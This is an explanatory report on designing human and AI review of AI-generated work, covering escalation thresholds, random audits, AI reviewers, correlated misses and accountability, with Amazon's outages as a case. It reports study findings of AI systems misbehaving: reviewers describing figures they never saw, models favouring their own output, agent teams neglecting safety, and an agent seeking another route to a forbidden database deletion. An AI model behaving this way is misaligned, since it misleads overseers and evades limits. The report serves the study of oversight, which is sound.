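When the assumption fell from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases needing review rose by 23 percentage points. Of the 496 policies, one for each of the 16 systems at each of 31 targets, 311 sent every case to a person.

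A ten-point change has such a large effect because review then does little to raise average accuracy. If reviewers are right 80% of the time, reaching 81% on the first set requires the accepted verdicts to be more than 81% accurate. At the 76% target, nine of the 16 systems had no usable threshold that achieved this, so they fell back on reviewing everything. The 311 also includes policies for targets above 80%, which even full review cannot reach with these reviewers. The number is therefore better evidence that the results are sensitive to reviewer performance than that most agents are useless.

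A 90% success rate may be optimistic. On the new cases, only about 55% of the verdicts that Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 escalated appear to have been right before review. To reach 90%, reviewers would have to correct about 78% of the wrong ones without overturning any right ones. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who had the full source article caught only about three-quarters of wrong answers. Clinicians should do better in their own field than members of the public, but escalated cases are likely to be harder than average. The success rate may fall as a firm escalates fewer cases, because those it still escalates are the hardest.

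Chatrath and colleagues also calculated the share of reviewed cases that must end up correct for each chosen policy to qualify. The share is 67.7% for Sonnet 5's policy and 80.5% for GPT-5.4's. A firm can have another expert check a sample of its reviewers' finished cases and compare the results with figures like these. If its reviewers are right 75% of the time, the firm could use Sonnet 5's policy but not GPT-5.4's.

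### Reviewing some of the confident outputs too

Seven of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use an AI reviewer while their agent is running, and none relies entirely on its score. The reviewer scores each response, and low-scoring ones go to human experts. The experts also check a random sample of the high-scoring responses, such as 5%, and the developers use the experts' findings to adjust the system.

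Without these random checks, a firm sees errors only in the outputs that its score flags. Suppose the research firm escalates 60 reports a week and accepts 140, of which 2% contain errors. A new filing layout then causes the extraction tool to misread columns with high confidence, and the error rate among accepted reports rises to 15%. About 21 wrong reports go out each week instead of three. The reviewer still receives 60 reports with much the same problems as before, so the review queue doesn't reveal the change.

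A 5% random check would cover seven of the accepted reports each week. It would have a 68% chance of finding at least one error in the first week and a 99% chance within four weeks. The firm can also use the checks to estimate the accuracy of accepted outputs, which it needs to calculate the reliability of the whole system.

The expert should not know which reports scored highly, because they may check those reports less carefully. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends comparing reviewers' verdicts with the automated decisions separately for each level of risk and each version of the monitoring system, so that good results on routine work don't hide failures elsewhere.

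Yorke's study of public-service AI shows how easily a score can stop working as a way to choose answers for human review. In all eight set-ups, Yorke flagged any answer that scored below 0.99. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but the share of answers flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

In the default set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of answers, and 83.6% of the unflagged answers matched the human labels. When the prompt asked the model to reason step by step before answering, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and 68.7% of the unflagged answers matched. A public body that made this change and kept the same threshold would send almost no answers to reviewers, although the answers were no more accurate.

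The cause may have been how the software extracted the score. It took a probability from one point in the model's output, and when the model reasoned first, that point could come before the final answer, so the result does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident. Yorke also did not test what human reviewers would do with the flagged answers.

For someone running the system, however, a badly extracted score is as harmful as an overconfident model. In the step-by-step set-up, about 370 answers that differed from the human labels would have passed without review. A random check of 5% of the unflagged answers would have covered about 59, including around 18 that differed from the human label.

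## Using AI to check AI output

A weekly random check lets the research firm estimate how often accepted reports are wrong, but nobody reads most of them. An AI reviewer can read them all cheaply. How many errors it catches depends largely on what evidence the firm gives it and whether it makes the same mistakes as the tools it checks.

### How an AI reviewer works

The firm sends the reviewer a draft, instructions and some evidence, and the reviewer returns a verdict that other software can act on.

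An instruction such as "check that this report is accurate" leaves the model to decide what to check. The firm could instead ask it to look up each of the report's figures in the filing, copy out the value with its year and page, and answer "matches", "does not match" or "cannot find". For each explanation in the report, the model could quote the passage that supports it. A language model can at least try to judge whether the passage supports the explanation, which fixed rules can't do.

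These checks only work if the reviewer has the filing. A reviewer that has only the draft can do little more than judge whether it is plausible, and may not report that anything is missing. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two models review conference papers, sometimes without the figures. Alharbi told the models to write "not assessable" about missing figures, but half of the reviews done without figures described them anyway.

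The verdict can be a pass or fail, a score, or a choice between two outputs. Scores can look more informative than they are. In Alharbi's sample, human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8. When the models had only the text, their average scores for every group fell between 7.0 and 7.2, so a pass mark based on them would do little to separate good papers from bad.

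### Comparing verdicts with human labels

To calibrate a reviewer, the firm compares the reviewer's verdicts with labels from people who have checked the same outputs thoroughly, then adjusts the instructions or the pass mark. Overall agreement with the labels is a poor guide because, if 10% of reports are wrong, a reviewer that passes everything still agrees with the labels 90% of the time. The firm needs to measure the catch rate (c) and the false-alarm rate (f) separately.

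It can then use the reviewer's flags to estimate the true error rate. The reviewer flags a share F of all reports, made up of the wrong ones it catches and the right ones it flags by mistake, so F = qc + (1 − q)f. Rearranging gives

q = (F − f) / (c − f).

If c is 80%, f is 5% and the reviewer flags 12.5% of reports, about 10% of them are wrong.

This correction still needs human labels, because they are the only way to measure c and f. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, studied methods that use a few reliable labels to correct many AI verdicts. They proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, these methods can at best halve the number of labels needed for a given precision. This limit applies to measuring how good a tool is, so an AI reviewer that saves few labels may still catch many individual errors.

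A calibrated AI reviewer can also become too lenient when the tool it checks improves. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that decided whether a client would accept freelance work such as 3D models and floor plans. Its developers set the pass mark so that it accepted about 3% of the projects from four older AI systems, as human evaluators had. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while they accepted 8.33%.

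The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order. The Center for AI Safety attributes the judge's excessive generosity to the difficulty of using professional software. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. Only someone who opened the 3D file would notice. The research firm should therefore label a new sample after it upgrades the drafting tool, even if it doesn't change the reviewer.

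### The case for AI reviewers

The most obvious advantage of AI review is its low cost. Lijo's October 2026 experiment on AI-written company briefs used 540 sessions, some for drafting and some for reviewing. They would have cost $9.27 at list prices, or less than 2 cents each. The research firm's reports are longer than these briefs, but even at fifty times that price, reviewing all 200 reports would cost less than $200 a week, whereas a person would need 40 hours.

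AI reviewers can also keep checking when there is nothing to find, which is hard for human reviewers. In one part of the experiment, Lijo gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 twenty correct drafts by Claude Haiku 5.5, without telling it how often Haiku was wrong. Sonnet looked up every figure in all twenty.

A firm can also use AI to apply the same criteria to every output, and irrelevant details may influence AI less than they influence people. Earlier research has found that human peer reviewers favour authors from prestigious institutions. When Alharbi attributed the same papers to famous universities or to invented minor ones, neither the AI scores nor the number of errors the AI found changed detectably.

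These are good reasons to use an AI reviewer, but a better drafting tool may be a cheaper way to get the same quality. In Lijo's comparison, having Haiku draft and Sonnet review cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and took 3.2 times as long. Neither method let an error through.

### How many errors they find

In an August 2026 audit, Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers. Each error contradicted something elsewhere in the paper. For example, an abstract claimed a 2.5-fold speed-up when the results gave 2.25. The two models tested, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found only 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. They found 22.2% when the prompt also told them to cross-check claims against the results, tables and figures. Supplying the figures raised the papers' scores but lowered the share of errors found.

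Both models are old, and a conference paper contains far more to check than a client report. A newer model did much better under easier conditions. In Lijo's experiment, each brief gave three figures for each of three companies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 could use a tool that showed the relevant line of a company's accounts. It caught all 25 planted errors when it had enough lookups to check all nine figures, 48% with three lookups, and 32% with one.

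The studies used different models and tasks, so they cannot show how much of the gap comes from progress in AI. They do suggest that the firm should give its reviewer a short list of claims and the exact pages to check them against, and record which pages the reviewer opened.

### Second opinions and independent checks

A second opinion on the same material is an independent check only if the second reviewer judges it in a different way, so that whatever misled the first reviewer won't necessarily mislead the second.

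Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, and a report goes out only if both pass it. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of errors. If they have exactly the same blind spots, both miss the same 20%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. For cases in between, let m be the share that each misses and ρ the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

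| Correlation between misses (ρ) | Errors that both miss | Wrong reports sent each week, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 20% | 4 |

Two models may miss the same errors because they learned from similar data or belong to the same family. They may also share a prompt that, for example, mentions arithmetic but not years, or rely on the same incorrect source. If the research firm gives both reviewers the extraction tool's table instead of the filing, both will read prior-year revenue as $371 million and accept growth of 11.1%, even if the models come from rival companies. One reviewer with the filing would be more useful than two without it.

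The firm can measure how much the two reviewers' misses overlap by giving both the same known errors. If the first misses 20 and the second catches about 16 of those, their misses look independent. If the second catches only two or three, it adds little to the first.

The overlap should be greatest when a model checks its own work. In Dastidar's test, Leni's small model, which compares recalculated spreadsheets with the task, rescued six tasks. When Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the spreadsheets, made the comparison instead, it rescued two. Dastidar's explanation is that the author model tends to rationalise what it has just written.

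This preliminary result comes from a single internal run, and the difference is four tasks out of 400. Leni had also trained the small model specifically for this comparison, so the swap changed more than which model did the checking. Part of that training used explanations written by Claude Opus 4.6, so the small model was not entirely independent of the author. Testing a strong model from another company would help to separate the effect of independence from that of specialised training, but Dastidar has not run that test.

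There is other evidence that models favour their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, reports results for six recent models on tasks from the group's own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, yet the models preferred their own output to better human work. Choosing between two pieces of work leaves more room for taste than comparing a figure with a filing, but the finding is a good reason not to let the drafting model decide whether its own commentary is good enough.

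### Misleading information about other tools

A firm can also compromise a reviewer's independence by what it tells the reviewer about the tool being checked. Lijo's prompt assumed that each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error lost 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

Lijo then gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 forty draft briefs, 12 of which (30%) contained an error. When the prompt stated the true error rate, the model checked every figure and no errors remained. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, the model checked only about two of the nine figures in each brief, and nine of the 12 faulty briefs went out with a wrong figure. The model corrected every error that its checks exposed.

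Given the costs in its prompt, it made sense for the model to skip the check at the stated 3% error rate, but that rate was false. A warning to treat the drafter's stated record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, the model described the 3% as unverified and then checked nothing. The research firm would do better to leave the error rate out of the prompt or use one from its own recent audits. It could also require a lookup for every figure, so that the model doesn't have to decide how much to check.

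This was a small test of one model, but *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) found a related problem in a much larger study of 11 AI set-ups that looked for security flaws in computer code. The models received notes from a program that analyses code without running it, and the researchers falsified some of the notes. A false assurance reported a safety check that did not exist, and a false alarm reported that an existing check was missing.

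DeepSeek's deepseek-chat identified 75% of the flawed pieces of code when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms raised its accuracy on repaired code from 67% to 79%, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. False assurances also reduced detection by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of seven newer models. Some other models' results barely changed, partly because they called most code unsafe whatever the notes contained.

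A note such as "all figures verified against the filing" may be more dangerous than a mistaken warning, because the reviewer is less likely to check it. Instructions in the prompt did not reliably fix this, and the most promising one failed on new data. Liu and Gao had more success using a separate request to check each note against the code, then showing the reviewer which notes had failed. When the notes gave false assurances, this recovered 12 percentage points of accuracy for deepseek-chat. The gain for a second model, Qwen-plus, was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

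### Why agents in teams check less

Adding agents, even agents whose job is to review, does not necessarily mean that anyone checks the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. The agents in each team all ran on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the researchers had made it impossible to meet both targets.

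The teams often failed to put safety first, while the single agents usually did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the single agents' programs caught about 59 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the teams' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. So a firm can't assume a more capable model will do better in a team.

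Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer on a team had one part of the system to build. Team members were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference was only 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

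Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified this behaviour from the logs, with access to the outcome of each run. It had to support its classifications with quotations, but access to the outcomes may still have made it more likely to find negligence in the bad runs. The explanation also fitted the news recommender less well, since these behaviours consistently accounted for the gap there in only one model.

Review by a partner, by other programmers or by the manager did not reliably close the gap between teams and single agents, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped in some cases. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the finished system and free to change any part of it. This brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task and close to it on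 the recommender for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

The study tested how agents handle conflicting goals and used only Claude models, so it does not measure how many factual errors a team would miss. But teams often divide work the same way. If the research firm attaches one AI reviewer to each of its four tools, each may pass its own part while nobody compares the finished report with the filing. One reviewer should make that comparison, with access to the filing and the ability to send work back to any tool.

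### A cheap screen before a stronger reviewer

In two-stage review, a cheap model checks every item and sends doubtful ones to a stronger model. *Jev-LiteMAS* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Jev, a model that picks from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Work that Jev approved went straight to the next step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash re-examined the rest and either accepted each piece or explained what to fix.

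The researchers planted errors in the intermediate work on maths and programming problems, and compared Jev with two other possible first-stage reviewers.

| Reviewer in *Jev-LiteMAS* | Maths errors flagged | Correct maths flagged | Code errors flagged | Correct code flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 95.3% | 4.0% | 91.3% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.7% | 1.3% | 92.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model | 61.3% | 0.0% | 44.7% | 0.7% |

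When the work contained planted errors, using Jev first reduced the text that the larger models had to process by 14.6% on maths and 21.7% on code, compared with having DeepSeek review everything, and the final answers were about as accurate. The small Qwen model had the fewest false alarms, so a firm that tested it only on correct work would have thought it the best of the three.

Errors that the screen releases are the main risk, because the stronger reviewer never sees them. If the screen catches a share c₁ of errors and the stronger reviewer catches a share c₂ of those it receives, the two stages together catch

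c₁ × c₂.

The total cannot exceed c₁. When two reviewers both read everything, by contrast, an error gets through only if both miss it.

Suppose 20 of the research firm's 200 reports are wrong, and the screen flags 90% of the wrong reports and 5% of the right ones. It sends 18 wrong reports and nine right ones to the stronger reviewer. If that reviewer catches 95% of the errors it sees, an average of 2.9 wrong reports still go out each week. Even a perfect reviewer would not catch the two wrong reports that the screen didn't flag. If the screen caught only 45% of errors, 11 wrong reports would go out however good the second reviewer was.

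If the stronger reviewer read all 200 reports, only one wrong report would escape. The screen avoids 173 strong reviews a week but lets through 1.9 more errors. If each escaped error later takes up 600 minutes of someone's time, the screen is worthwhile only if a strong review takes more than about 6.6 minutes, or the equivalent in money. A person who spends 12 minutes on each report is easily above that threshold. An AI model that costs a few cents a report may not be, and the firm should then probably use the better model for every report.

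A firm that uses an AI screen can test it with planted errors, but it should also have people check some of the released reports, because planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. In Lijo's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught 89% of the planted errors that copied a figure from another company in the same brief, which left an obvious duplicate, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds.

### Who checks the AI reviewer

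An AI reviewer can make mistakes, so its work also needs checking, as does the work of any second AI reviewer added to check it. Alharbi's study included an extra check of this kind, in which an AI editor read each full paper and its two AI reviews before deciding whether to accept the paper. The editor made the same decisions as a simple rule that accepted any paper with an average review score of at least 6. Since average scores were above 7 for both good and bad papers, the editor probably accepted nearly everything.

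People can estimate how often an AI reviewer fails by auditing a random sample of its work instead of repeating every check. Suppose a person audits 20 randomly chosen reports each week from those the reviewer has passed. At 12 minutes each, this takes four hours a week. If the first 300 audits, which take 15 weeks, find no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of passed reports are wrong.

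An audit of the reviewer must be more thorough than the reviewer's own check, and its result no longer holds once the tools or the reviewer's instructions change. The sample must also come from reports the reviewer passed, because checking flagged reports reveals only false alarms, not missed errors.

Small audits give only rough answers. Alharbi used an AI judge to decide whether each review had found a planted error, then personally rechecked 63 of its verdicts and agreed with 92.1% of them. With a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 83% to 97%. That is enough to show that the judge was not guessing, but not that it was wrong less than 5% of the time.

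An audit measures only an average, so a person should still check each of the ten reports a week that clients will publish, using the AI reviewer's verdict as additional evidence.

Audits may show that a firm doesn't need the AI reviewer. In Lijo's experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. If the briefs are independent, its error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence. With the costs in Lijo's prompt, checking was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so about 67 briefs without such errors would have been enough to justify skipping it.

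## How organisations replace informal checking with a designed system

A designed validation system divides the work of checking among several people and tools, so it's easy to leave part of it with nobody. If the research firm drops its AI reviewer, for example, somebody has to make that decision, and somebody has to answer to the client if it was a mistake. When one analyst requested, read and sent every report, both jobs fell to that analyst, who also had the filing to hand and could hold back a report that looked wrong.

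### Responsibility, authority and ability

A person has responsibility if they answer for an error, authority if they can stop an output, and ability if they have the time, evidence and skill to judge it.

Suppose the firm puts a reviewer's name on all 200 weekly reports and changes nothing else. The reviewer has 20 hours for 40 hours of checking and cannot open the filings, and the fourth tool sends every report at five o'clock whether or not anyone has finished checking it. When a client complains about the 11.1% figure, the reviewer gets the blame because the log shows that they approved the report, and the firm learns nothing about its extraction tool. The manager asks the reviewer to be more careful, which won't help because the next report will also arrive without its filing.

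An error can also get through when a reviewer lacks only one of the three.

| What the reviewer lacks | What happens to the report with the 11.1% |
|---|---|
| Ability | They could hold it but see no reason to, because the figures in the draft agree |
| Authority | They find the correct 8.4%, but the report goes out on schedule |
| Responsibility | They could find and stop the error but assume that someone else is checking |

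Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. Their paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common these arrangements are. They recommend a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions, access to the primary evidence, a named person responsible for the whole system, and protection for reviewers who object.

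That protection matters because sensible objections are often wrong. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a report contains an error. Holding it for a check takes an hour, while sending a wrong report leads to ten hours of rework. The reviewer should hold it, since the hour spent checking saves two on average. But four out of five such holds will be unnecessary, and if the manager complains about each one, the reviewer will stop holding reports. Dan Leiva, who runs an AI advisory firm, similarly argues in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that a named person must be able to call a halt without penalty, or nobody will.

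A manager also has to accept that good reviewers miss things. In the earlier example, a reviewer with time to check every report fully still let four wrong ones through each week. It is fairer to judge reviewers by the share of errors they catch than by the number that escape, because that number also depends on how many errors the tools make.

Responsibility is easier to assign when each tool has a narrow job, as Relins and Birks (2026) argue about policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. A tool that produces only a risk score makes a limited contribution to a decision, so an organisation can say where the software's part ends and an officer's begins. A general-purpose model may produce both the analysis and the argument for its conclusion, which makes that division less clear. For the research firm, this is a reason to keep extraction, calculation and drafting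 separate even if one model could do all three. Separating them adds handoffs but leaves a record of which tool produced a wrong number.

### What happened at Amazon

Amazon is the best-documented case of a large company changing how people oversee AI-assisted work, although it disputes much of what newspapers have reported.

The dispute began with an outage in December 2025 at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to Techzine, it lasted 13 hours and followed changes that engineers had allowed Kiro, an Amazon AI coding tool, to make. The Stack reports that a senior employee told the Financial Times there had been two such outages, both foreseeable. Amazon replied in February that there had been only one, and that it had affected a single service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and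 said the same thing could have happened with any tool or without one. It then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

The two accounts of the December outage are partly compatible. An AI tool may have made the damaging change, and it could do so because it, or the engineer using it, had too much access. Amazon attributed the outage to excessive access and responded by tightening access controls.

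In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, as Roytburg (2026) describes in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. One lasted about six hours and kept shoppers from checking out. The Financial Times reported that an internal briefing had linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes. It also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for every such change. The claim about senior approval spread widely, for example in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

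Amazon published a rebuttal on 11 March, saying that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, that none had involved AI-written code, and that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI were false. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The same statement says that the cause of this incident was "unrelated to AI" and blames systems that let one team's mistake spread too far. This is hard to accept as written, because a person relied on a wrong AI output and an outage followed. The output was an escaped error even if better safeguards would have limited the damage. However, nothing published establishes that AI-written code caused any of the March outages. Roytburg cites the Financial Times' finding that someone deleted a reference to AI from the briefing before the meeting.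 The documents do not show whether the deletion was a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment.

The incident also resembles an error passing along a chain. A wiki page went out of date, a tool turned it into advice, and the engineer presumably received the advice without being told the page's age. A second engineer's approval of the change would have helped only if that engineer knew the page was old or checked it.

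Amazon reportedly tightened its controls, but the rule differed from the one in the headlines. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes internal documents that set temporary rules for about 335 critical retail systems. Engineers changing these systems had to get extra approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks. Amazon told the magazine that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval for every AI-assisted change. If both accounts are right, the extra scrutiny depended on how much damage a change could do, not on whether AI had helped to write it.

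That would be the better rule. If one senior engineer had to approve the work of eight colleagues who each made five AI-assisted changes a day, spending 15 minutes on each change would take ten hours a day. The senior engineer would have the responsibility and authority to review the changes but not enough time, and would soon be approving changes without reading them. Engineers may already have been short of time. Techzine reports that several blamed job cuts for an increase in urgent incidents they had to handle, which Amazon disputes.

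### Amazon's later statements about oversight

In June 2026, the Amazon security vice-president Eric Brandwine criticised human approval of AI agents in an interview with the technology news site The Register. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports his view that having a person in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". He said that people who approve one action after another do it well at first, then adequately, and before long poorly. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA* explains that he objects to approval at high speed, not to human oversight in general. His claim fits the research on approval fatigue, but he supported it with experience and a comparison to nurses who stop responding to false alarms, and he added no measurements.

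Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Employees are responsible for the actions of the agents they deploy, including any outage caused by a script they never approved. Each agent has its own identity, so the log records which agent acted and on which employee's behalf. Amazon also sets a maximum level of access for each agent, prohibits some destructive actions, and generates narrower permissions for each task. Brandwine added that an agent refused permission to delete a database may look for another way to do it, and that explaining why the action is forbidden works much better.

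With this approach, people exercise judgement when they deploy an agent rather than each time it acts. This is reasonable if the person deploying the agent has the authority to limit what it does and understands it well enough to set sensible limits. An employee who has to use an agent that another team configured has neither the authority nor the understanding, so holding them responsible for its actions would only change who gets the blame.

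In late October, Amazon published revised guidelines on how to judge its software engineers. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) presents them as a shift of emphasis from engineers' tools to their outcomes. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported in November that the guidelines put results for customers ahead of how much AI an engineer uses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*, Amazon warns in the guidelines that counts of AI use, code changes and code reviews are deeply flawed measures unless someone connects them to results. If a company rewarded engineers for the number of reviews they completed, they would probably complete more reviews but read the code less carefully.

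The incidents affected a retail website and a tool for tracking cloud costs, Brandwine was talking about agents in general, and the October guidelines concern how to assess engineers. The sources therefore do not support a single sequence in which outages led to approvals, approvals failed, and Amazon then gave up on them. It is also unclear from the reports on the 90-day regime whether outages became rarer.

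### Cases outside software

Documented cases from other kinds of work are scarcer and less detailed. Cognizant, an IT services and consulting company, uses AI agents in its internal processes. Its chief AI officer, Babak Hodjat, told TechTarget that a person must sign off on agents' transactions where criteria such as legal review, regulation or ethics call for it. Cognizant builds this requirement into the agent, so a hurried employee can't forget it. As the company comes to trust its agents, it lets them make more decisions alone. A second agent may then watch the first and call in a person when a transaction falls outside the usual scope.

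Cognizant's arrangement gives someone clear authority over sensitive transactions. Hodjat does not say what evidence that person sees, how long they have to decide or how often they refuse, or how Cognizant decides that an agent has earned more trust. Random audits would be one way to decide. Without something like them, Cognizant may trust an agent more only because nobody has noticed an error recently.

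The small African law practice had a librarian check legislation against the official gazette. It specified who would check, which source to use and what kind of claim to check, details that are missing from the Cognizant account. A librarian also knows how to find the current version of a statute. It is unclear, however, whether the librarian could stop a partner from sending an unchecked opinion.

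Customer service illustrates how a firm can assign skilled people to a task and later lose those skills. Fern Halper, an industry analyst, points out in the TechTarget article that call centres often use AI agents for routine calls and pass the exceptions to people. Junior staff used to learn the business on the routine calls. If they no longer handle them, the firm may eventually have nobody who can resolve the exceptions. This is a warning, not a measured result, but it matches the evidence that reviewers lose skills they don't use.

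### How many organisations have assigned the work

Three vendors have surveyed how far firms have got. All of them sell products that such surveys could help to promote.

Macabacus, which sells review tools, surveyed its users in finance and professional services about how they check AI output. Under30CEO reports that only 23% had all four measures that Macabacus considered necessary: a named reviewer, a list of approved tools, a check for factual accuracy and a check for fit with the brand. About 62% thought an AI error had reached a customer or a senior decision-maker in the past year, though nobody audited the work to confirm this.

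The 23% figure may make firms' checking look worse than it is, because it counts only firms with all four checks. A firm with a careful reviewer but no brand check would be left out, though it might still catch most factual errors. If the four checks were equally common and firms adopted them independently, 69% of firms would have each one, because 0.69^4 is about 0.23. The individual shares may be lower than that, since a firm with one check is more likely to have the others.

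Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* reports on a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries by Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. Of those surveyed, 85% thought it important to see when a model invents an answer, but only 58% said they could reliably catch it. In addition, 38% said their organisation had not decided who is responsible for a misbehaving agent. For example, an agent might get stuck in a loop and call an internal service thousands of times a minute. Engineers see a performance problem and the security team sees a possible attack, so each may wait for the other to act.

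The data software company Veeam also found no settled owner. According to Help Net Security's *Only 7% of companies are ready for the AI agents they deployed*, companies variously named innovation, engineering, data and security teams, and a fair number said several groups shared the job with no real structure. Respondents were more confident of spotting a misbehaving agent when the head of security owned the problem, and less confident when nobody clearly led. Being confident doesn't mean a company would spot the agent, and companies with a strong security chief may be better run in other ways. Still, Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar pattern in teams of AI agents, where a safety lead responsible for the whole result helped to close the gap with single agents.

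The surveys used different questions and samples, so their percentages can't be combined. They all found that many organisations deploy AI before deciding who checks it. All three sponsors have an interest in their customers believing this, but it is probably true.

### The usual changes

Organisations that move beyond informal checking tend to make some of the same eight changes. The table separates practices that at least one organisation reportedly uses from those that experts only recommend or that follow from the evidence on checking.

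| Change | Documented practice | Still only advice |
|---|---|---|
| List tools and handoffs | Some finance firms keep lists of approved tools | List the handoffs too |
| Name owners | At Amazon, whoever deploys an agent answers for it | Give one person the finished result |
| Write acceptance standards | A law practice checks statutes against the official gazette | Write a standard for commentary |
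| Rank outputs by risk | Amazon's temporary regime covered about 335 critical systems | Set the tiers from measured error rates |
| Automate routine checks | The same regime included automated reliability checks | Try new rules in warning mode first |
| Define escalation | Cognizant requires sign-off for legal and regulatory reasons | Work out how many cases each trigger will create |
| Keep records | Amazon logs each agent under its own identity | Record which evidence the reviewer opened |
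| Feed escaped errors back | Amazon has a long-standing process for reviewing incidents | Review near misses as well |

Most of these examples come from the companies' own descriptions or from press reports. They show that the practices exist, but not that the practices reduce the number of errors that get past checking. No organisation is known to have made all eight changes in this order. The order is a recommendation, and it has some logic because a firm can't name an owner for a tool it doesn't know about, and a program can't apply a standard that nobody has written. A firm that already has a serious problem should fix that first.

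Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to name the people responsible for their agents and to keep records of what the agents do, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). In the same article, the Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout says that most large firms have difficulty governing their agents together because the agents run on several companies' systems, each with its own controls. She recommends independent tests when one provider supplies both the agents and the controls on them.

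Small firms can do much of this quickly. Under30CEO suggests a single page that names the approved tools, the review owner and the checks required before anything is sent outside the firm. It also says that the person who wrote the prompt should not be the only one to check the answer. This is good advice as long as that person still takes part in the check, because they often know things about the output that a second reviewer does not.

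### The changes at the research firm

The research firm could start by following one report from the filing to the client's inbox and recording every tool and handoff along the way. The official chain has four tools and three handoffs. But an analyst may also be pasting finished drafts into a personal chatbot to shorten them, which adds a fifth tool and another handoff after the last gate. Veeam found that almost every organisation knows its staff use unapproved AI tools, so the firm shouldn't rely on its list of software purchases.

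Next, it would name two owners. The analyst who covers the company would own the finished report and could hold it back. An operations manager would own the gates and decide when to change a rule. Naming only an owner for each tool would leave no one responsible for the whole report. When the extraction tool takes $371 million from the wrong column, the owner of the calculation tool can truthfully say that the arithmetic was right, and the owner of the drafting tool can truthfully say that the draft matched the calculation.

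The acceptance standard could be short. It would write down the gates' rules on figures, arithmetic and recipients, and require every explanation to cite a passage that supports it. The reviewer would spend most of their time checking these citations, and two reasonable people may still disagree about whether a passage supports an explanation well enough.

The firm already has risk tiers, but they require about 21 hours of review a week and its reviewers have 20. It should find the extra hour or produce slightly fewer reports before it names anyone as responsible for the result.

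Escalation has to work in both directions. A report that fails a gate goes to the reviewer, and a reviewer who doubts a report can stop the fourth tool from sending it. If a manager releases the report over the reviewer's objection, the log should record the manager's name and reason, and responsibility moves to the manager.

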